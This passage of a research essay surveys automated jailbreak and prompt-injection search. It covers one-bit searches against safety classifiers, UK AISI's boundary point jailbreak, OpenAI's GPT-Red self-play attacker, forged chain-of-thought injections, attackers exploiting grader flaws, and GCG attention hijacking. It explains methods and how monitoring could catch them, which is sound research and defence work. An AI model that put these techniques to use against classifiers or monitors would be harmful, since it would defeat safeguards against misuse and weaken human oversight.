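A search improves an attack by changing it and checking whether the change helped. A toy classifier that works with numbers instead of text shows how many queries that check can take. Each candidate attack has a strength and each test case has a difficulty, both between 0 and 100. The classifier passes a candidate if its strength is at least the test case's difficulty. The attacker sees only whether each candidate passes and wants one that passes at difficulty 100.

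If the difficulties are spread evenly, a candidate of strength 1 passes 1% of randomly chosen cases and a candidate of strength 2 passes 2%. The usual formula for the number of trials each candidate needs is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates and $\bar p$ is their mean. The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference between equal candidates at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

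| Pass rates | Trials per candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

The last row shows that a gap of one percentage point is harder to detect at 50% than at 1%, so low success rates aren't noisier in themselves. Hard requests are difficult because even doubling a low success rate changes it by very few percentage points. Each tenfold drop in the rate means that detecting a doubling takes about ten times as many queries.

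### Shared cases and chosen cases

The formula assumes that each candidate faces its own random cases, so one of them may do better only because it drew easier ones. Testing both on the same cases removes this source of noise. If $A$ and $B$ are the two results on a case,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is zero when the candidates are tested on separate cases and positive when they share cases, because a case that is hard for one candidate tends to be hard for the other. Sharing cuts the variance by two-thirds for the candidates of strength 1 and 2, and by more than four-fifths for strengths 50 and 60. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

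Testing candidates on the same cases helps even more in the toy example because the classifier has no randomness. The candidates of strength 1 and 2 disagree on 1% of cases, and a single disagreement is enough to tell which is stronger. A set of 300 shared cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one. With real attacks, each candidate may pass some cases that the other fails, so the attacker would need several disagreements before trusting the ranking.

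Most of those 300 cases are still wasted, because a case that every candidate passes or every candidate fails doesn't help rank them. With a case of difficulty 1.5, one query per candidate would be enough to rank them.

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses its questions this way. In one version, query by committee, the program keeps several models and requests the right answer only for examples on which they disagree. Active learning can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. To find a candidate's strength to within a point, for example, the attacker can try difficulty 50, then 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range for a total of seven queries. With random cases, estimating a pass rate near 50% to within one point takes about 9,600. Both procedures get one bit per query, but in the halving search each answer is as likely to be yes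 as no, so the attacker learns as much from it as one bit allows.

An attacker on a real system doesn't know how difficult its test cases are and has to use queries to find out. Choosing cases near a candidate's limit also distorts the picture of its overall strength, because it may pass half of them and still fail every case that matters. In the toy example, any gain in strength helps at difficulty 100, but a real attack could improve on easy cases in ways that don't help on hard ones.

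### Price's identity

Many search programs keep a population of candidates, discard the weak ones and make altered copies of the rest. George Price, an engineer who turned to evolutionary genetics in his forties, found an equation that describes how such a population changes. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, presented it as a treatment of selection in general, with genetics as an application. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, writes it as

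$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait, such as a candidate's strength, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in its average. The number of copies a candidate leaves is $w$, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the last term is the effect of changes in the trait between a candidate and its copies.

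For example, a population might have five candidates with strengths 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58, an average of 50. The search tests them all on one case and refills the population with exact copies of those that pass. If none pass, the result gives no basis for choosing between them, so the search keeps all five.

| Difficulty of the case | Candidates that pass | New average strength | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
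| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 44 | 4 | 52 | 2 |
| 52 | 2 | 56 | 6 |
| 56 | 1 | 58 | 8 |
| 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

At difficulties 10 and 90, every candidate leaves the same number of copies, so the covariance is zero and selection produces no improvement, even though the candidates differ in strength. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance of fitness, and average fitness rises in proportion to that variance. The group-relative update has the same limitation, since equal rewards provide no learning signal.

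Difficulty 56 gives the largest gain but leaves five copies of one candidate. The next round can't improve on them until random changes make the copies differ. Mode collapse stalls an attacker in the same way, because selection removes the variation it needs.

The copies must also resemble their originals. At difficulty 52, selection adds 6 points. If the changes then lower the copies' strengths by 2 points on average, the net gain is 4. If the changes scramble the copies until their strengths average 50 again, the last term is −6 and the net gain is zero. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, used Price's equation to make this condition explicit for genetic algorithms. Earlier explanations had depended on a correlation between the fitness of parents and offspring without stating it.

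Critics object that the Price equation is a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is one but rejects the objection, because mathematics often makes progress by rewriting the same quantity in a more revealing form. The objection has some force for search, since the equation doesn't show an attacker how to create useful variation or what the population will look like after 100 rounds. But it does show that a round in which every candidate gets the same answer can't make progress by selection, however many queries it uses.

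### The Boundary Attack on image classifiers

Researchers developed search with one-bit feedback by attacking image classifiers. A slight change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mistake a cat for a bus. By 2017, most methods for finding such changes used the classifier's gradients or confidence scores, or found the changes on a substitute model and transferred them. Existing attacks that used only the final label worked only on simple models or simple sets of images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack that was effective on large networks and natural photographs.

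The attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, rather than with the photograph. It takes small random steps towards the photograph and keeps a step only if the classifier still gets the image wrong. The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels until it looks almost the same as the photograph.

The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them leave the input misclassified. Brendel and colleagues aim for half because the boundary is then roughly flat at the scale of a step. At that rate the attacker also can't predict the answers, so each one is informative.

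The table compares it with two gradient attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The last column gives the median squared difference from the original image, in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Attack | Predictions used | Gradients used | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 | 0.75 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1.0 |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by gradient attacks, but it needed 75 times as many predictions as the Carlini & Wagner attack. It used most of its queries to shrink a change that people could already hardly see.

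Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Distillation made the networks' gradients useless to attackers but left the networks about as easy to fool as before. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, and on handwritten digits it needed changes only slightly larger than on unprotected networks. It also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, although most of the changes were much larger and some were slightly visible.

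Searching for a jailbreak on a hard request is more difficult than the Boundary Attack's search because there is usually no working attack to start from and no way to measure how far the search still has to go. The Boundary Attack always starts from an image that works, and it can measure its current image's distance from the photograph without querying the classifier.

### The UK AI Security Institute's result

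In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that automated search can work with only one yes-or-no answer per query. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used this feedback to find universal attacks on two deployed safeguards against biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.

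| Safeguard, as of November 2025 | Queries | Cost | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The score measures how many of the required technical details a response contains, and the averages leave out empty responses. Further prompting raised the first score to 68%. In an earlier public contest, people attacked a version of Constitutional Classifiers for a total of about 3,700 hours, in more than 300,000 chats, and found one fully universal jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind on their systems. OpenAI qualified this by saying that earlier automated attacks had started from attacks written by people.

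Distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% one takes 2,300 trials per candidate, so 660,000 queries would allow only about 140 such comparisons. A search that tested its candidates on separate random cases would have had little chance of succeeding. In the theoretical part of the paper, Davies and colleagues explain their search's progress with the ideas in the toy example: a version of Price's identity, queries concentrated where candidates disagree, and shared test cases. They leave open why an attack developed on a single request works on so many others.

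The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, the repeated flags would probably have ended the search. The search attacked only the classifiers. The researchers got past the main model's own refusals, which they describe as much easier, by adding a jailbreak that a person had found. They did not test classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot from one try to the next, where a single answer would be less reliable.

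The low dollar cost is also misleading because it excludes months of research. UK AISI withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the method. According to its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both replicated it.

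### Monitoring across many queries

Davies and colleagues conclude that a better classifier is unlikely to be enough, because the search can adapt to any safeguard that checks one conversation at a time. They recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. A simple form of this is banning an account after repeated flags.

A hypothetical example illustrates why this should work. Suppose the classifier flags one in 1,000 messages from ordinary users. After 20 messages, an ordinary user has a 2% chance of having been flagged at least once. An attacker whose queries are as informative as possible is flagged about half the time, so it would have about ten flags after 20 messages. It could choose safer queries that are flagged only 1% of the time, but each answer would then provide at most 0.08 bits of information instead of 1. The attacker would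 need roughly 12 times as many queries, and its flag rate would still be ten times that of an ordinary user.

A biologist with legitimate questions may also collect flags, so a strict limit would shut out some honest users. An attacker can split its queries among many accounts, so the monitoring has to link those accounts. Monitoring also can't stop someone who uses a finished attack text only once, so it has to detect the search while it is running.

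Both companies have developed countermeasures against this specific attack. UK AISI said at publication that it was still working with the companies to test and improve them, but it did not describe the countermeasures or report how well they work.

Later tests provide only indirect evidence. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tried 1,500 combinations of published jailbreak techniques on each of four models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A safeguard that withstands all 1,500 combinations could still fail against a search that adapts over several hundred thousand queries. The institute's own red team has continued to break safeguards. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports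 that the team got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, but does not describe the method.

The institute may not be able to repeat such tests on the next models, which would make it hard to check whether the countermeasures still work. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports from September that neither company will let the institute test its new models.

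## GPT-Red: attacker and defender trained together

Most of the attackers described so far search against a target that doesn't learn from their attacks, but Active Attacks alternates between training its attacker and patching the target. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, trains both at once, an approach known as self-play. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that earns a reward when it makes a model fail, while several target models, called defenders, earn rewards for resisting.

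GPT-Red looks mainly for prompt injections. These can be direct, where a user writes a message to override the developer's instructions, or indirect, where the attacker's instructions are in material that an AI agent reads. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, multi-message attacks and attacks that use images, so its results are weaker evidence about getting past refusals.

### Simulated tasks and valid attacks

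OpenAI builds the training environments from ordinary tasks it already uses to train its models, such as browsing, reading email, calling functions and editing code. The program pauses the defender when it reads outside material and lets the attacker rewrite part of that material. In one task, the defender has to write an agenda for a youth football camp, and the attacker controls one search result and tries to get a fraudulent payment instruction into the agenda. The attacker's other goals include getting the defender to leak simulated private data or delete a directory.

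The attacker may change only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the task's rules, such as those on format and length, and an invalid attack gets no reward. Without these checks, the attacker could get rewards by editing things a real outsider can't reach.

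For jailbreaks, a rubric grades how close the defender's response comes to a maximally harmful answer, so the attacker gets partial credit for partial progress. Two filters limit cheating. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

The attacker still found errors in the scoring. In one direct-injection task, the defender's instructions prohibited Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this, so the attackers earned some of their training rewards through flaws in the tests rather than in the defenders.

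### Drafts before the final attack

GPT-Red can test drafts before it submits its final attack, which is the only one that counts towards the reward. It writes a draft to a file, runs it against the defender, and then reads what the defender did and the judges' assessments. It often also receives the probabilities of the defender's tokens, which an outside attacker may not get. It can write code to test many variations at once.

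Testing drafts before submitting one makes the attacker's reward less sparse. Suppose 5% of drafts work. An attacker that submits its first draft earns a reward one time in 20. If it can test 20 independent drafts first, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. If a draft that worked once has a 50% chance of working again, the submitted attack succeeds about a third of the time.

Wallace and colleagues compared this procedure with Best-of-N, using an attacker whose weights stayed fixed. With the same number of calls to the defender, revising drafts succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of calls. Revision had done worse than Best-of-N in Hu and colleagues' test of PAIR, but that test used a small attacker model.

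### Keeping successes and failures mixed

For each attack, the program picks a task, a defender and a goal. The attacker submits its text, the program inserts it, and the defender continues. The defender is rewarded for finishing the original task as well as for resisting the attack. If it were rewarded only for resisting, it could learn to ignore everything it reads, which would stop injections but make it useless as an agent. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

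If the attacker or the defender improved much faster than the other, nearly every attack would succeed or nearly every one would fail, and learning would stall. Wallace and colleagues describe no explicit rule to prevent this, like the score threshold in Curriculum of Models. They rely on both sides improving together and on a varied set of defenders.

The table shows invented success rates for an attacker over three rounds of training. The last column gives the share of 64-attempt groups with at least one success and one failure. A group-relative update needs both in a group if rewards are yes or no.

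| Which side trains | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mixed groups in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker | 20% | 90% | 99.9% | 6% |
| Only the defender | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Both | 20% | 35% | 15% | over 99.9% |

When both sides train, the attacker might find a new approach in round 2, such as posing as an administrator, and the defender might learn to resist it in round 3. The success rate can stay in the range where both can learn as it moves up and down, but it may not. If the defender learned to resist every approach the attacker knew, the rate would fall towards zero.

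Having several defenders reduces that risk, because an attacker that almost never succeeds against one can still learn from the others. Similarly, easy tasks seemed to help with hard ones when Burzyński and colleagues trained on both together.

Using a variety of defenders also counters mode collapse. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues instead trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses, and attacks it found against one didn't always work on the others.

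During one self-play run, the attacker's success rate against a defender repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist an approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks appeared only later. Self-play can cycle, with each side forgetting how to handle old strategies. To check for this, the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every saved defender, so the attacker was accumulating skill.

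Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test drafts, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest on new direct injections and reached the best final result. This is the paper's cleanest evidence for self-play, because only the attacker differed.

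### Comparisons with people and with GPT-5.5

For the full system, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a suite of earlier models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. They attribute the system's strength to more drafts per attack, more varied settings and more training. Their experiments support the claims about drafts and training, but none isolates the effect of more varied settings.

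The researchers compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection. They removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). The text of the paper gives the ranking but not these figures.

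Part of this gap comes from testing drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans without access to the defender and much better with it. Training also helped, since GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of drafts. The result covers only scenarios that somebody had already set up, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

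In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios, and could apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones.

GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. At least one of these attacks used fake metadata to pose as a trusted administrator, as human fraudsters have long done.

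### The fake chain of thought

OpenAI most emphasises the "fake chain of thought" attack. Reasoning models write out their thinking, the chain of thought, before they answer, and then act on its conclusions. In this attack, text the attacker controls imitates the defender's reasoning, so the defender treats the imitation as a conclusion it has already reached and acts on it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied essentially the same attack under the name "CoT Forgery" and proposed an explanation. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, with tags marking the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools and the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify a passage's source largely by how it sounds, even when its tag marks a different source.

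A language model wrote one forgery for each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, and each was sent without revision. Across six OpenAI models from 2025, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and for standard jailbreaks. The rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. Placed in a web page, the forgery made agents leak a file of secrets in 56% to 70% of attempts.

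The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when a language model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on the same passages of web text with different tags, so it could learn only the effect of the tags. In one conversation, the probe gave the model's real reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% after the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% after they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words.

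Rewording changes many things at once, which Ye concedes, in comments posted as charlescye, makes other explanations harder to rule out. A second experiment avoids this by keeping the injected command fixed and changing only the words that introduce it. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe scored the command as least like a user's message to 70% when the score was most like one.

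### Who found it first

OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that its researchers had not seen this type of attack before GPT-Red found it (*Meet GPT-Red*). After the article was published, a team with no connection to OpenAI contacted the magazine, which added a note to the article. The team had found a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and it updated its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work.

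The public record suggests that Ye and Cui had the attack before OpenAI. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes their contest entry, which already included both the forged reasoning and a classifier for the role tags. Ye and colleagues' own write-up dates the attack to late 2025, and their paper followed in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also attacked GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning written to sound compliant, so more than one group had the idea.

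OpenAI's claim to have found the attack earlier in private is hard to check. Its paper calls the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery but gives no date. GPT-Red's developers told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on the model for more than a year, which would mean the project began before the contest. But the paper describes training GPT-Red's precursors "over the last six months", which points to early 2026. OpenAI's earlier post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), shows that by December 2025 the company had a red-teamer trained with reinforcement learning.

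So Ye and Cui published first, and OpenAI may have found the attack independently. The missing date also matters for judging GPT-Red's ability to discover attacks. If its precursor found this one after the contest entry became public, the underlying language model could in principle have been exposed to a description of it.

### GPT-5.6 before and after

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. To make the test harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of successful attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld some datasets and all the coding-agent tasks from this training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in various tests.

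| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections from GPT-Red | not given | 0.05% |
| Fake chain of thought | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 contest's scenarios | not given | under 4% |
| Strongest attacks and withheld tasks | not given | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | over 90% (GPT-5) | under 23% |

The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's announcement and the last row from MIT Technology Review; the others are from the paper. GPT-5.6 also resisted all but one of the human-written attacks from the contest, and the researchers considered that one misgraded. Some of the remaining failures in other tests may also be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say noise sometimes makes a perfect score impossible.

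The most widely quoted attack success rate, 0.05%, is for the easiest case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the model's safety documentation gave higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Even at 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

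GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI had also used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train several models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

GPT-5.6 also trained on output from GPT-Red, the same attacker that later tested it. GPT-Red could still adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the tests, but it had been trained against older models. A harder test would continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how far its success rate recovers. In the self-play runs, the attacker's success rate dropped after each improvement by the defender and then rose again, so one would expect a low rate just after the defender's training even if weaknesses remain.

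A model can also resist attacks by refusing more often or doing less. OpenAI says it tested for this and found that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions.

Ye and colleagues have a different worry. They say the leading commercial models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but seem to do so by distrusting their own reasoning when it looks unfamiliar, rather than recognising where the text came from. If so, the models might act less consistently on the reasoning they write down, which would make them harder to oversee. The evidence is anecdotal so far, and Ye and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 for this.

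The improvement did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT and tested them against attackers that adapt over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new versions performed about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings and treats the jailbreak results as provisional, so the results may not apply to the July version. But they are consistent with GPT-Red's limited training on such attacks.

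### GPT-6 Astra and outside tests

OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 18 times fewer attacks succeeded. Astra's resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. These tests again use GPT-Red's automated evaluations, and scores this high leave little room to measure further progress.

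Astra's jailbreak tests are more informative about whether the training generalises. OpenAI used GPT-Red and other attackers to write a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had played no part in the training. Astra refused at high rates and earlier models did worse, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favour because OpenAI had designed the prompts to break earlier models. In a separate test, attackers that adapt over several messages made repeated attempts, and a single harmful answer counted as a failure. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, although these attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

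Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the attacker, trained the defenders, and designed most of the tests. OpenAI won't release GPT-Red because it could help real attackers, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments, though they can still attack the released models. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 11% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.4 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so substantial weaknesses remained after that training. FAR.AI's July test of GPT-5.6 Sol covered jailbreaks, not prompt injection. For Astra, OpenAI also ran injection tests with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools.

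## What the attackers learn, and whether they find general low-level techniques

In all eight cases, researchers gave the attacker something to learn from on requests where nearly every attempt fails. Even an attacker that learns a lot this way may find only a prompt that works on one request and one model, or repeat a trick that people have shared on forums for years. A red team gains most from new techniques that work across many requests and models.

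| Method | Access to the target | Source of a usable signal | Where the learning is stored | Queries or training | Carries over to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) | Weights | Probability of a compliant opening | A suffix | About 256,000 evaluations per suffix | New requests, some other models |
| h4rm3l and Adaptive Instruction Composition | Responses | Listed techniques that sometimes work | A pool of programs, or a small network | About 10,000 attempts per target | New requests, some other models |
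| AutoDAN-Turbo | Responses | Rises in a judge's score | A written library | About 60,000 calls to build the library | New requests, other models |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Responses, and a target it can weaken | Imitation, then weakened targets | The attacker's weights | Training on 5,000 requests | Other models |
| Red-TTT | Responses | A graded reward | A temporary adapter | About 240 queries per request | Very little |
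| Curriculum of Models | Weights | Weakened versions of the target | The attacker's weights | About 25,600 attempts per task | New tasks, after joint training |
| One-bit search | Flagged or not flagged | Test cases that separate the candidates | An attack text | 660,000 to 800,000 queries per safeguard | New questions |
| GPT-Red | Responses, often token probabilities | Defenders that train alongside it | The attacker's weights | A very large training run | New scenarios |

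The costs are hard to compare because GCG's evaluations run on the attacker's own hardware and only score a fixed opening, whereas every query of the one-bit search went to a commercial service. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $200 on a joint training run, four times the cost of a single-task run, but a jointly trained attacker also works on new tasks.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

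Curriculum of Models succeeded on 0.9% of attempts at one of its Gemma tasks. Red-TTT succeeded on 63.7% of requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it had 120 attempts at each. An attacker that succeeds on 0.9% of independent attempts has a 66% chance of at least one success in 120, so the two attackers could be equally strong. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since about 5,100 earlier attempts at the Gemma task had failed, while Red-TTT's requests included easy ones.

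Even the same attack on the same model gets different results in different papers. When Zou and colleagues ran GCG separately for each request on Llama 2, it succeeded on 56% of them. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports about 45%, and *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports 34%. The three tests used different requests and judges.

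A model's default system prompt also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) edited the weights of Llama-2-7B to stop it from refusing. The edited model answered 22.6% of HarmBench requests with Meta's default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

Some test sets are also small. Nearly all the percentages in Nurlanov and colleagues' main results are multiples of 1/41, so the test set apparently had 41 requests. Their attack's lead over GCG on GPT-4 Turbo (22.0% against 19.5%) would then be a single request.

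### Four tests for an attack primitive

An attack primitive is a reusable component of attacks that someone can state apart from any one prompt. A component found by search would have to pass four tests to count as a new and general one:

- It works on many different requests.
- It works on models other than the one it was developed on.
- Researchers can isolate it by ablation, meaning that the attack fails when they remove this component and keep the rest.
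- It was not already on people's lists of jailbreak techniques.

The last test depends on how broadly one reads the lists. "Role-play" covers any persona an attacker could invent, and "obfuscation" covers any unusual spelling. If the categories are broad enough, nothing is new. If every string counts as its own technique, everything is new. It helps to separate four levels at which an attack can work. For the target that refuses to reveal the endings of detective novels, they would look like this:

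- **Token pattern:** a string of word fragments that no person would write, placed after the question.
- **Text transformation:** the question in Morse code.
- **Framing:** a claim that a reading group has finished the book.
- **False context:** a passage that imitates the target's own reasoning and concludes that endings are allowed.

The next table gives the results of the tests at each level, and the rest of the section gives the evidence.

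| Level | Many requests | Other models | Isolated by ablation | Absent from human lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token patterns | A minority of them | Uneven | Yes, on small open models | The strings are, the mechanism only partly |
| Text transformations | Yes | Uneven | Hardly tested | No |
| Framings | Yes | Often | Hardly tested | No |
| False context | Yes | Yes, mostly within one company | Yes | Possibly, when first found |

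### How suffixes draw attention away from the request

GCG's suffixes look like noise, so reading them doesn't explain why they work. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined the target model's internals instead. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, optimising each suffix for a single request. They then paired every suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes still worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

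A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into later positions. A chat system inserts a few marker tokens, which the user doesn't see, between the user's text and the model's reply. The model forms the start of its reply at these markers, so attention has to bring information about the user's request to them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers. The attacks consistently failed, whereas blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text broke them only occasionally. To test whether the suffix only produces the opening words of agreement, they forced the reply to begin with agreement and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than produce the opening that GCG optimizes for.

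They also ran the experiment in reverse, taking what attention had delivered to the markers in a successful attack and copying it into a failed attack on the same request. In most of 300 pairs, this alone made the failed attack succeed.

To measure how strongly a suffix dominates the last marker, they split the total attention output $y$ at that position into the contributions of each part of the prompt. The dominance of a part with contribution $c$ is

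$$D=\frac{c\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

and the dominances of all parts add up to 1. As an invented example with only two dimensions, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), so the suffix has a dominance of 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The model would then start its reply with little information about what the request was.

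GCG's suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak that tells the model to agree and cooperate. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The correlation persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on attacks that the model refused, so success alone doesn't explain it. But even in that layer, dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank.

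To test whether dominance makes suffixes work on more requests, they added a reward for it to GCG's loss and again optimised on one request at a time. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On a small Qwen model it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, an increase close to the margin of error.

A defence based on the same finding weakens the strongest 1% of the attention connections from the user's text to the markers. It cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points. However, the test used only existing suffixes, and an attacker who reran the search against the defended model might find suffixes that work in some other way.

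These experiments give the clearest ablation result for anything an automated attacker has found. But Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only GCG, on three models with at most 8 billion parameters, and did most of the analysis on one of them.

### The refusal direction

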